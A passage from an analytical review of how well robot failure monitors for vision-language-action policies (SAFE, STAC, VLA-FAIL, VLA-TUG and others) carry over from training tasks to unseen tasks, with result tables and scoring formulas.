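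The task list gives some support to the diversity explanation, though the plots don't establish it. Eight of the 13 Franka tasks involve moving an object to a particular place. The other five are closing a door, closing a drawer, pressing a button, setting a cup upright and unfolding a cloth. A random draw of three tasks includes at least one of those five about 80% of the time. A monitor that has learned from missed grasps and bad placements may struggle to detect when the robot fails to unfold a cloth. But the published scores are averages over splits, so they can't show whether tasks like this one were responsible for the lower result.

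### Is the real world to blame?

The Franka test differed from the simulated ones in more than its use of a real robot, so the larger loss there, 23 points against 3, may not be due to the move from simulation to reality. The Franka tasks were, at least nominally, new to the policy as well as to the monitor. The recordings also ran to a fixed length, unlike the shortened LIBERO ones, so a monitor could learn what failure looks like at the end of each seen task, which would raise its seen-task score without helping on other tasks. Fixed length can't be the whole explanation, because the SimplerEnv rollouts also ran to a fixed length and SAFE-MLP lost only 4.7 points there.

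The policy also affects the gap. The 3-point figure averages over several policies, while the Franka test used only π0-FAST. The simulated gap with π0-FAST was 9.6 points, which is a fairer comparison for the 23-point gap in the Franka test.

The conference slides for *SAFE* include a test of OpenVLA on a second real robot, a WidowX arm, and Gu and colleagues released the rollouts from both arms. The WidowX set has 532 rollouts of eight pick-and-place tasks, which are much more alike than the Franka tasks. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) used both sets to retest SAFE-MLP in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*. They also tested on LIBERO, adding a policy called UniVLA, and averaged every result over 21 task splits.

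| Policy and test | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73.6 | 69.5 | 4.0 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 88.2 | 83.2 | 5.1 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 86.3 | 79.8 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 74.4 | 63.8 | 10.6 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 10.6 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 79.2 | 63.9 | 15.2 |

On the WidowX arm, the monitor lost only 5 points and scored 83.2% on unseen tasks, higher than on any of the simulated tests, so real hardware evidently doesn't rule out transfer. For each of the two policies tested in both settings, the loss was only somewhat larger on the real arm than in simulation, and it differed more between policies than between settings.

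I would be a mistake to lean too hard on the 5-point figure.

That figure depends on the loss used in training. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained the same network with a standard yes-or-no loss instead of the accumulating one, it lost 14 points on the WidowX and 15 on the Franka. Scores on the unseen tasks themselves followed a more consistent pattern, with all seven trained monitors in their comparison scoring higher on the WidowX than on the Franka. That fits the idea that similar tasks help, although the two tests also used different policies.

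*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports a large loss in simulation. It measures balanced accuracy, so its gaps also include any error in where the alarm threshold is set. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, SAFE-MLP fell from 78.8% on seen tasks to 64.1% on unseen ones with π0.5 as the policy. It was then tested with the same policy on a real xArm 6, using two sets of tasks. It fell from 99.2% to 79.7% on CUBE but rose from 78.4% to 87.8% on KITCHEN. Since the robot and policy were the same for both sets, the choice of tasks can evidently determine whether accuracy falls or rises.

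These results make task diversity a plausible cause of the large Franka gap, but nobody has isolated its effect. A study could do that by using one robot and one policy, and comparing withheld tasks that resemble the training tasks with others that don't.

### When unseen tasks score higher

Two monitors in *SAFE* also did better on tasks they hadn't trained on, as one did in KITCHEN. SAFE-MLP rose from 72.7% to 73.5% with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, and STAC rose from 83.1% to 85.3% with π0-FAST.

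STAC's result is easier to interpret because the method learns nothing from the training rollouts, so seen and unseen tasks are effectively the same for it. Its 2-point gain must come almost entirely from which tasks and rollouts happened to fall on each side of the split. Other scores that involve no training moved further, including one based on the policy's least confident action token, which gained 8 points on the same benchmark. With only three splits, shifts of this size can easily hide a real loss or create a false one.

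SAFE-MLP's gain with OpenVLA is well within that range. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues reran the test with 21 splits, they found a 4-point loss instead. SAFE-MLP showed a loss in all six of their tests.

On the Franka, all five untrained scores did worse on the unseen tasks in the original five splits, by 4 to 7 points, even though they had not been trained on the seen ones. Over the 21 splits of the rerun, a similar group of untrained scores lost 3 points at most. These scores are all close to chance, so they are a rough control, but they suggest that the original splits withheld somewhat harder tasks, which probably explains part of the 23-point gap. The rerun's estimate of 15 points, from the same recordings, is the better one to use, although almost all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the rerun's lower score on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the two teams' scores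 are within half a point of each other, at about 64%.

### Training that carries over better

Some of the loss may come from how the monitors learn. Park and colleagues argue that labelling every step of a failed rollout as a failure teaches the monitor to treat a lot of normal behaviour as a warning sign. They instead train their own monitor, Hide-and-Seek, so that the highest score in a failed rollout exceeds the highest score in a successful one by a set margin, wherever those scores occur. Training also finds the point where a failed rollout's score rises most sharply, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

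On CUBE, Hide-and-Seek fell from 96.6% on training tasks to 91.4% on withheld tasks, a loss of about 5 points, compared with almost 20 for SAFE-MLP. On VLABench, its improved training raised scores above SAFE-MLP's on both training and withheld tasks, but it still lost 14 points between them, almost exactly as many as SAFE-MLP.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning. They train the monitor's output at each step to match its output one step later, and train only the final output to match the outcome. For the recurrent monitor on the Franka, this raised ROC-AUC on unseen tasks from 56.7% to 68.4%, the best result on that set in these studies. Performance on seen tasks also rose, so the gap between seen and unseen tasks shrank only from 14 points to 11. The technique made the non-recurrent network worse, leaving it at 51.2%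 on unseen Franka tasks.

### A stand-in for the single-task test

None of these gaps directly measures how much a single-task test overstates a monitor. The seen-task score in *SAFE* comes from a monitor trained on three, seven or ten tasks.

A single-task monitor could score higher than a multi-task one on its own task, because it can use details that matter only there. It could also score lower for lack of data. On LIBERO-10, it would have 30 training rollouts instead of 210, and with π0 only four or five of the 30 would be failures. On a different task, it would probably do worse than a multi-task monitor, since nothing in its training would have kept it from relying on details specific to its own task. If so, the measured gaps understate how much a single-task monitor loses when it is used on another task.

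Choosing settings on the same seen-task rollouts used for testing has the opposite effect. Gu and colleagues picked the best of 12 combinations of settings for SAFE-MLP on the Franka this way, which inflates the seen-task score and widens the gap between seen and unseen tasks. Researchers could measure the gap directly by training a separate monitor for each task, choosing its settings on rollouts reserved for that purpose, and testing it on its own task and all the others.

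## Why can a monitor that works on one task fail on the next?

A monitor can fail on a new task because what it learned from the old one no longer applies. Its method can also be unsuited to the new task, and then retraining may not help. Good evidence supports both explanations, but most of it comes from tests that alter a familiar task or train a separate monitor for each task. It is partly conjecture how much they explain drops in performance on tasks withheld from training.

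### Learning only from successes

Success-only monitors are attractive because a robot can fail in so many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show six different ways one policy failed to put a square onto a peg. Their system, FAIL-Detect, first turns the robot's latest observations, its planned actions or both into a failure score, which should be low when they resemble data from successful rollouts. It then uses successful rollouts to set a separate alarm threshold for each timestep, because normal scores rise and fall during a task.

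They compared nine ways of computing the score, and two stood out. LogpZO trains a network that gradually transforms observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. For a new observation, it computes the corresponding noise vector *Z* and uses its squared length as the score:

*s* = ‖*Z*‖²

An unusual observation should produce a longer vector. RND, short for random network distillation, uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on successful data. The score is the squared difference between their outputs:

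*s* = ‖*f*_random − *f*_trained‖²

The trained network has had no practice on unfamiliar inputs, so its error there is usually larger.

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks (Can, Square, Transport and Toolhang) and two real ones, in which a pair of robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Their main simulated results compare the scores 16 times, on each of the four tasks, with and without a bump to the camera, using two measures of accuracy. LogpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of these comparisons and RND in 10. LogpZO came first in at least nine, STAC in four and RND in two. On the real robots, LogpZO came first in seven of 12 comparisons, but STAC was too slow to be included. In simulation, STAC used a single constant threshold while the others had one for each timestep, so those results compare thresholds as well as scores.

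LogpZO and RND seem good at recognising departures from a known routine. But each test used a task whose successful runs the monitor had already learned, so the ranking gives little evidence of which score would do best on a new task.

### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

Agia tested the assumption behind success-only monitors in a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. The policy succeeded on 91% of attempts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes and proportions. Three monitors compared features of the current camera images with those from successful rollouts. They raised no alarm on 95 to 98% of successful attempts with familiar boxes, but they raised an alarm on every attempt with unfamiliar ones, including those that succeeded.

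One of the three image-based monitors used the policy's own image features, and it raised its alarms on unfamiliar boxes after an average of 1.6 seconds. STAC took almost 15 seconds to detect the same failures, so the image-based monitor was probably responding to the box rather than to a mistake. STAC caught 99% of the failures with unfamiliar boxes and raised no alarm on 93% of the successes. Pooling the two kinds of box would have hidden much of the difference, because the three image-based monitors were still 78 to 79% accurate overall. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, a monitor of the same kind did well because unfamiliar states there happened to coincide with failure.

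Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue in *EqC* against treating novelty as failure. A capable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene without help, in which case interrupting it would only be disruptive. A policy can also fail in a familiar scene because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small control errors build up.

The policy starts with a random plan and improves it in steps. Their own monitor checks whether those steps follow the pattern learned from demonstrations. On LIBERO tasks and altered versions of them, it reached a ROC-AUC of 92%, compared with 84% for a monitor based on the policy's training loss. However, the test pooled conditions with very different failure rates, and the altered versions kept the original tasks. The result supports looking beyond novelty but doesn't show that this signal would work on a new task.

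*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) gives more direct evidence that harmless changes cause false alarms. Its monitor tracks pairs of objects, such as a gripper and a cup, and ignores unusual behaviour in pairs that don't matter to the current stage of the task. Removing this filter raised the true-positive rate from 59% to 86%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 12% to 70%. The filter was essential for placing an object in a bowl and for setting a cup upright. For pouring, the false-positive rate was 17% with or without the filter, and removing it helped the monitor catch more failures.

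Some alarms on unfamiliar successes may be justified. When Xu and colleagues changed the real-robot set-up, such as by crumpling the towel, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes triggered alarms on nearly all successful attempts. They suggest that these successes were often slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. If so, part of the apparent confusion between novelty and failure comes from disagreement over what counts as success.

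### How a test can reward novelty detection

A test can hide this weakness if the robot nearly always fails in unfamiliar set-ups. For each real-robot task, *VLA-FAIL* combines about 50 attempts in familiar set-ups with about 30 in unfamiliar ones, where most of the policies fail. Suppose a robot succeeds on 40 of the 50 familiar attempts and three of the 30 unfamiliar ones. A monitor that raises an alarm in every unfamiliar set-up and never in a familiar one would catch 27 of the 37 failures and interrupt three of the 43 successes. Its balanced accuracy would be 83%, even though it would be no better than chance at telling failures from successes within either group.

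If a better policy succeeded on 21 of the 30 unfamiliar attempts, the same monitor would catch nine of 19 failures and interrupt 21 of 61 successes, so its balanced accuracy would fall to 56%. Detecting novelty is a reasonable way to predict failure when a policy can't cope with anything new, but it becomes less useful as policies improve.

Novelty can also disrupt the ranking of rollouts, because a new task needn't raise every distance-based score by the same amount. Let *n* be the change in the policy's features caused by the new task and *d* the further change caused by a mistake. A score based on squared distance from normal is then

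‖*n* + *d*‖² = ‖*n*‖² + 2*n*·*d* + ‖*d*‖²

On a familiar task, *n* is close to zero, so the score is roughly ‖*d*‖² and a mistake raises it. On a new task, the middle term can be large and negative. If *n* is (10, 0), a successful attempt scores 100, but a failed one with *d* = (−1, 0) scores only 81, so the monitor ranks the failure as more normal than the success. This simplified example shows how a distance-based monitor could lose ROC-AUC on a new task, but it is conjecture that this explains the losses in published tests.

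### Learning one task's routine

In *SAFE*, LogpZO and RND each lost about 9 points of ROC-AUC on withheld tasks in simulation. Gu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the networks learned details of the training tasks that didn't apply elsewhere. The drop makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Overfitting is also hard to separate from novelty in a monitor that scores departures from normal data, because the more closely the monitor fits the old tasks, the more unusual a new one will seem.

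Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open or closed, than on the camera images. This could mislead a monitor on a new task, because an open gripper halfway through an attempt probably means a dropped cup if the robot was carrying one, but may mean nothing if it is closing a drawer. Thresholds that change with time could add to the problem, because they follow the timing of one task. Xu and colleagues didn't test either effect on a withheld task, though.

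Some monitors are designed around a particular task. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks each labelled object and measures its distance from the closest path that the same object took in an expert demonstration. It also checks whether the objects move relative to one another as they did in the demonstrations. If a new task requires the robot to put a plate somewhere else, even a perfect attempt will take the plate away from every stored path.

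RAFAIL needs demonstrations of each task for a different reason. A vision-language model uses them to identify the relevant objects and determine when each pair of objects matters, and a separate detector then learns how each pair normally behaves. This preparation lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. Without demonstrations of the new task, it could not reliably identify which pairs to track.

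### Failures that look different

Even a monitor that handles novelty well may look for the wrong kind of failure. STAC, for instance, looks only for erratic planning. To compare the plans sampled in successive rounds, Agia uses several measures of distance between the two sets, including maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, this is

*D*² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

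Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If half of its sampled plans go left and half go right in both rounds, *D* is close to zero. Comparing one random plan from each round would show a disagreement half the time, even though nothing had changed. If all the plans go left in one round and all go right in the next, *D* is large. STAC adds up these distances over the rollout, so either one sharp change or many small ones can set off an alarm.

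In simulated tests where most failures happened while the robot's plans stayed consistent, such as when it stalled, STAC caught only 44% of the failures. Agia's full system, Sentinel, adds the vision-language model. It caught 93%, but the false-positive rate rose by 7%. When a real robot had to push a chair into place, STAC caught eight of ten failures and Sentinel caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful attempts.

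*VLA-FAIL* uses a cheaper check called action chunk consistency, or ACC, which needs only one plan per round. For each coordinate of the gripper's position, it takes the average difference between the old and new plans over their overlap and divides it by the range of movement in that part of the new plan:

disagreement = average of |old position − new position| / range of movement

ACC averages this over the three coordinates. A 3 cm difference gives a value of 0.75 if the new plan covers 4 cm, but 0.10 if it covers 30 cm, because the same error matters more during a small, precise movement. A minimum range keeps tiny differences from producing huge scores when the robot is almost still.

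One change of plan can be perfectly sensible, so ACC smooths its score over time:

new score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × current disagreement

A single disagreement of 0.75 raises the score from zero to 0.075. If the disagreement continues for ten rounds, the score reaches 0.49. The smoothing prevents many false alarms but delays real ones.

The second detector in *VLA-FAIL*, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance or LLMD, measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its fine-tuning data. The policies in this test build their plans from random noise, which also affects the features. LLMD therefore computes the features with the same noise sample every time, so that changes in them come from the robot's observations. For each position *i* in the plan, it stores the mean *μ*ᵢ and covariance *Σ*ᵢ of the features *f*ᵢ. Its score is the largest squared distance across all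 positions:

LLMD = maximum over *i* of (*f*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)ᵀ *Σ*ᵢ⁻¹ (*f*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)

The combined monitor raises an alarm if either ACC or LLMD crosses its threshold. It adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each round of planning.

ACC works well when a failing robot moves in rapid jerks, as in the block-stacking and toy-kitchen tasks. LLMD tends to do better when the robot keeps repeating an unsuccessful action or makes a default movement that doesn't suit the scene. Both can miss a robot that calmly stops or ignores part of its instruction. A monitor's result on one task therefore depends partly on how the robot fails there.

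### Choosing a monitor on one task

The real-robot results in *VLA-FAIL* show how easily testing on one task can lead to a poor choice of monitor. The tasks were stacking blocks, putting cubes in a drawer, stacking cups, a long task in a toy kitchen, stacking T-shaped objects and loading a toy mixer. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for X-VLA, the smaller of the two policies tested. ACE measures how spread out the policy's sampled plans are. Diff adds noise to a plan and measures how well the policy can remove it.

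| Task | No-signal score | ACE | Diff | STAC | ACC | LLMD | ACC and LLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Drawer | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Kitchen | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stack T | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
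| Mixer | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The no-signal score is the share of attempts that failed, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

Someone who tested only on Cups would choose STAC, which had the lowest score on all five other tasks. Its scores on those five were below the no-signal score, so it tended to rank successes as more suspicious than failures. With thresholds calibrated on successful rollouts, it caught no failures on any of the five. Even on Cups, its alarms came late, and it had the worst AUCPDT of the six methods.

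The results change with the policy. With π0.5, STAC beats the no-signal score on all six tasks and reaches 0.92 on Kitchen. ACE is now the risky choice, because it is the best method on Mixer, at 0.93, but the worst on Blocks, Drawer, Cups and Stack T. In simulation, on altered LIBERO tasks, STAC is the best method on all four task groups with X-VLA and the worst on all four with π0.5.

The reason for STAC's reversals isn't clear. *VLA-FAIL* suggests that STAC raises false alarms when a policy is deciding between several valid options, because it also considers plans that the robot never carries out. That should make Cups especially difficult, since the robot may choose among several cups, but with X-VLA, STAC does best on Cups. The overlap between successive plans may also matter. For X-VLA, it is listed as 20 actions for Cups and ten for the other tasks.

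Small differences in the table mean little, because most tasks have only about 80 to 100 attempts and the published confidence intervals come from rescoring the same rollouts. STAC's failures are too large to explain this way. A method's worst result relative to its competitors is more informative than its best. With X-VLA, the combination of ACC and LLMD is never more than 0.06 behind the leader, but with π0.5 it falls 0.25 behind ACC alone on Kitchen, so combining detectors isn't a complete solution.

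### What tests on several tasks can establish

RAFAIL and Robot-WATCHDOG both include several tasks, but neither tests its monitor on a task left out of training and calibration. Schneider and colleagues collected 12 demonstrations of each of three tasks for training and calibration, then tested the monitors on 178 new attempts at the same tasks. RAFAIL had an overall balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 65% for ACE, its closest competitor.

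The ranking again changed from task to task. One version of RND was the best monitor for the task of placing an object in a bowl, with a balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 67% for RAFAIL. The same version reached only 52% on pouring and 50% on setting a cup upright, where it raised an alarm on every attempt. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a single configuration of these monitors may not be robust across tasks. The exact rankings are uncertain because each task had only 12 to 18 successful attempts, so one extra false alarm would raise the false-positive rate by 6 to 8 percentage points. But chance is unlikely to explain false alarms on all 18 successful attempts at setting the cup upright.

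Rolland and colleagues used four tasks from BotFails, a public dataset, and two tasks of their own. They ran each test ten times, each with a different split of the expert demonstrations between training and calibration. The repeated runs show how much the results depend on the choice of demonstrations, but not how much they depend on the choice of tasks, because every run tested the monitor on the same task its demonstrations came from.

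The path-based monitor averaged an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.81 on both datasets. A second monitor, which learned to predict how the objects would move, averaged 0.62 and 0.65. The second monitor scored higher on only one task, sorting waste from a moving conveyor belt, so a test on that task alone would have favoured the method that was weaker overall.

Both studies give evidence that a method can produce useful monitors for several tasks, as long as someone supplies demonstrations of each one. A single-task test can't show that much, but neither study establishes that a monitor trained on one task will work on another. FAIL-Detect and *VLA-FAIL* leave the same question open, because neither tests a monitor on a task withheld from its training data.

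### When one task is enough

A single-task test is appropriate for a robot with a fixed job. A company whose robot packs the same product all day can calibrate a monitor on successful attempts at that job and test it on new attempts. The company doesn't need the monitor to work on other tasks, such as folding laundry.

The extra work can also be small. *VLA-FAIL* is designed for fine-tuned policies, and its real-robot policies used 100 demonstrations of each task. LLMD reuses those demonstrations, so it needs no new ones. If the company fine-tunes the policy again for a new job, it can refit the monitor at the same time.

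This argument doesn't extend to a general-purpose policy that receives an instruction nobody prepared for. The monitor can't be refitted on demonstrations of the new task because none exist, and the policy's original training data may be unavailable or too large to process.

Even a robot with a fixed job will encounter changes such as new packaging or different lighting. A test of its monitor should include those changes, and enough successful attempts under them to show whether the monitor responds to failure or to any change.

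## Does the loss grow as test tasks become less like training tasks?

For a monitor trained only on moving bowls, moving a bowl of a different colour is a small change from the training tasks, and stacking bowls is a large one. If the loss grew steadily with the size of the change, engineers could estimate it for a new task from how closely that task resembles the training tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues come closest to testing this. They withheld three kinds of task from their own monitor, VLA-TUG, and from eight others. All nine did worst on new skills, the kind least like the training tasks, but most did not get steadily worse as the tasks became less familiar.

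### Three kinds of unseen task

The main test uses LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark with about six tasks per training scene, so that a policy can't work out what to do just by recognising the scene (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Podolinsky and colleagues chose 218 of the benchmark's tasks and recorded 2,180 attempts by GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. The robot failed in 1,258 of those attempts.

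They described each task by its skill and its signature. The skill is the basic movement, such as stacking objects or pushing a button. The signature combines the skill with the kind of object, the spatial relation, the landmark and the length of the task. For "place the green bowl to the right of the bowl drainer", the signature would be placing, a bowl, "to the right of", the drainer and a single step.

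The table lists the splits, with examples that illustrate each rule.

| Split | Withheld from the monitor | Example | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | Individual tasks | Placing the red bowl in the basket, when training includes another bowl going into the basket | 175 | 43 |
| New combination | Every task with a given signature | Placing any bowl to the right of the drainer, when training includes bowls going elsewhere and other objects going there | 162 | 56 |
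| New skill | Every task that uses one skill | Stacking the smallest bowl on the middle-sized one, when training includes no stacking | 159–209 | 9–59 |
| LIBERO-10 | Three tasks | – | 7 | 3 |
| Real robot | One task | – | 7 | 1 |

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the new-skill test eight times, withholding a different skill each time. The same policy produced all the LIBERO-X rollouts, so the splits change what the monitor has learned but not how the robot behaves.

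### Learning from what comes before a mistake

In each round of planning, VLA-TUG reads internal features from one layer of the policy. It averages the features for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, then joins the three averages into one vector *e*ₜ of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network reads these vectors in order and updates its memory *u*ₜ, which a smaller network *g* turns into a failure score between 0 and 1:

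*u*ₜ = LSTM(*e*₁, …, *e*ₜ)

*s*(*t*) = σ(*g*(*u*ₜ))

Two other outputs predict the type of failure and match a short description of what the robot is doing. The design resembles SAFE-LSTM and differs from it most in the training labels. Podolinsky and colleagues gave the *SAFE* monitors the same 6,144 numbers as input.

VLA-TUG's training labels every step of a failed rollout up to the failure onset as a failure and ignores the later steps. It labels every step of a successful rollout as normal. Podolinsky and colleagues reason that a monitor trained on the later steps would learn what a failed scene looks like, such as a bowl lying on the table, but not what leads to one. They don't label those steps normal either, because the scene already shows a failure.

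They tested this choice by changing only the labels. Suppose a failed rollout lasts 50 rounds and the mistake becomes apparent in round 20. The table shows how each of four schemes would label this rollout, and the early-detection area VLA-TUG reached with each scheme on unseen tasks. Chance performance is at most 20%.

| Labelling scheme | Failure | Normal | Ignored | New task | New combination | New skill |
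|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the onset (VLA-TUG) | 1–20 | – | 21–50 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Whole rollout (as in *SAFE*) | 1–50 | – | – | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Short window before the onset | 14–20 | 1–13 | 21–50 | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Short window and everything after | 14–50 | 1–13 | – | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

Compared with whole-rollout labels, VLA-TUG's labels added 17 points on new skills and 16 on new combinations, but only 2 on new tasks. The metric, early-detection area, favours VLA-TUG's labels because it counts an alarm raised after something has gone wrong as a miss, and a monitor that learns mainly from the aftermath of mistakes tends to raise its alarm then. The comparison is good evidence that VLA-TUG's labels produce earlier alarms, but it doesn't establish that they make a monitor better at telling failed rollouts from successful ones.

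VLA-TUG's labels also did not help everywhere. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, they gave 47.9% on unseen tasks, compared with 52.0% for whole-rollout labels, a difference well within the variation between splits.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) recommend almost the opposite labels. They treat the robot's behaviour before the onset as normal and everything from the onset onwards as failure. They also label temporary mistakes in rollouts that eventually succeed. Marking all this by hand is slow, so they first train the monitor on rough warning signs in the robot's actions, such as freezing or swinging wildly. They then label only the roughly 15% of rollouts on which the monitor is least certain.

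Ma and colleagues trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks with π0 and tested on the other seven. On the unseen tasks, FailureSpot reached a ROC-AUC of 82% for separating failed rollouts from successful ones, compared with 68% for SAFE-MLP. For separating individual failing steps from normal ones, the figures were 91% and 77%. But when Podolinsky and colleagues tested FailureSpot on new skills, its early-detection area was only 19.6%. They had to rebuild it from the paper, which may have reduced its performance. The goals also differ, since Ma and colleagues want to identify when a robot is failing, while Podolinsky and colleagues want to predict that it will fail.

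A monitor can predict a mistake only if something in the features changes beforehand. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) gives some evidence that it does. Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image and trained a simple monitor to identify the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed rollouts, it ranked those steps above others with a ROC-AUC of 97%. When they shifted the image instead of covering it, the ROC-AUC fell to 69%, even with the same tasks and starting positions. Part of the signal may therefore have come from the covered image, or from how far the robot had got in the task.

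Early labels can also reward a monitor for recognising difficult tasks, because an alarm at the start of an attempt always counts as early. The LIBERO-X scores pool many tasks, so they may partly reflect this. But the effect alone can't explain VLA-TUG's lead over the *SAFE* monitors, because whole-rollout labels also reward recognising difficult tasks.

### The best monitor on seen tasks can be among the worst on unseen ones

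The next table gives early-detection areas on seen and unseen tasks for six of the nine monitors.

| Monitor | New task, seen | Unseen | New combination, seen | Unseen | New skill, seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TUG | 67.9 | 40.2 | 67.0 | 47.0 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 64.6 | 40.4 | 64.7 | 41.2 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 59.3 | 42.3 | 53.7 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6 | 30.6 | 64.4 | 22.3 | 71.2 | 15.9 |
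| Euclidean nearest-neighbour | 70.5 | 28.5 | 65.4 | 19.7 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
| STAC | 21.0 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 24.6 | 21.5 |

On the new-skill split, the Mahalanobis monitor scored highest of the nine monitors on seen tasks and second-lowest on unseen ones. The Euclidean monitor fell from second to seventh, while VLA-TUG rose from third to first. Anyone who chose the monitor with the highest seen-task score would have picked one that did no better than random alarms on a new skill. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, because VLA-TUG led the Mahalanobis monitor by 23 points on unseen skills, and their standard deviations across the eight skills were 7 and 10 points, respectively.

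The Mahalanobis method may fit its training tasks too closely. It estimates how 6,144 features vary together, once for successful steps and once for failed ones, and each estimate contains about 19 million distinct numbers. If a new skill produces features far from both groups, being closer to the old failures than to the old successes may be weak evidence of failure. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

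Seen-task scores were still useful for comparing similar monitors. VLA-TUG, SAFE-LSTM and SAFE-MLP, all networks trained on successes and failures, ranked in the same order on seen and unseen skills. The reversal was between these networks and the monitors that measure distance.

Park and colleagues found a similar reversal with π0 on LIBERO-10. On time-weighted accuracy, which penalises late detection, the Mahalanobis monitor was the best of 12 on seen tasks, at 71.5%, but fell to 54.3% on unseen ones. Their own monitor, Hide-and-Seek, rose from 69.3% to 70.5%. With OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis monitor's balanced accuracy fell from 67.0% to 51.3%, barely above chance.

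However, distance-based monitors don't always lose much accuracy on unseen tasks. In Park and colleagues' CUBE tasks on a real arm, the Mahalanobis monitor's balanced accuracy was 68.3% on seen tasks and 68.1% on unseen ones. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-10 test with π0.5, the same method scored 85.7% on seen tasks, the best of the methods tested, and 40.2% on unseen ones, the second-best. A high score on seen tasks can't be used to predict whether a monitor's accuracy will drop on unseen ones.

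Some reversals in the ranking of monitors may be due to chance. In Ma and colleagues' test with π0-FAST, a version of STAC scored 14 points higher in ROC-AUC on seen tasks than a small network trained on a few hand-labelled rollouts, but 6 points lower on unseen ones. The 14-point difference is uncertain because each run used only 60 rollouts to test seen tasks.

### Why the decline isn't smooth

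Of the three LIBERO-X splits, new tasks should be the mildest change from training and new skills the most severe, with new combinations in between. The two distance-based monitors' scores on unseen tasks fall at each step. VLA-TUG instead scored highest on new combinations, at 47.0%, compared with 40.2% on new tasks and 39.0% on new skills. Six of the nine monitors, including both from *SAFE*, did better on new combinations than on new tasks.

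This doesn't show that new combinations are easier for a monitor, because each split withholds different tasks. Failures may be easier to predict in the 56 tasks of the new-combination test than in the 43 tasks of the new-task test. Podolinsky and colleagues ran each test three times, but with the same unseen tasks every time. VLA-TUG's scores varied by only about a point between runs. That variation comes from the choice of training rollouts and the network's random starting values, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change with another 43 tasks.

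The new-skill average weights all eight skills equally, although one covers nine tasks and another 59. A rare skill with unusual failures therefore affects the average far more than it would if every task counted equally.

STAC learns nothing from the training rollouts, so its scores give a rough check on how much the choice of tasks matters. It scored about 28% on new tasks and new combinations, but 21.5% on new skills. Unfamiliarity can't explain that drop, so failures in the new-skill test were probably harder to predict. SAFE-LSTM scored 10 points lower on new skills than on new tasks and SAFE-MLP scored 19 points lower, while STAC dropped by less than 7. Some of the SAFE monitors' loss therefore probably comes from never having trained on the skill, but STAC's scores are too close to chance to correct precisely for task difficulty.

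Wang and colleagues designed five levels of difficulty for testing policies, which offer a more controlled measure of distance from the training tasks. Level 1 moves the objects slightly, level 2 moves them further, level 3 rearranges the scene, level 4 changes the objects' appearance, and level 5 rewords the instructions. Each level keeps the changes from the one before. The average success rate of five policies fell at each step, from 39% at level 1 to 8% at level 5. Podolinsky and colleagues took their tasks from the first three levels, but their splits don't build on one another in this way.

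A cleaner test for monitors would keep the unseen tasks fixed and vary the training tasks. For example, researchers could train one monitor on stacking tasks and another on an equal number of rollouts of tasks without stacking, then test both on the same ten new stacking tasks. Both monitors would have to predict the same failures, so any difference in their scores would come from the training.

### How large is VLA-TUG's advantage?

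Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TUG's relative margin over SAFE-LSTM grows as test tasks become less like training tasks, from −1% on new tasks to 14% on new combinations and 30% on new skills. On new skills, SAFE-LSTM scores 30.1% and VLA-TUG scores 39.0%, a difference of 8.9 percentage points, or 30% of SAFE-LSTM's score. VLA-TUG scores almost the same on new tasks and new skills, so the margin grows mainly because SAFE-LSTM gets worse.

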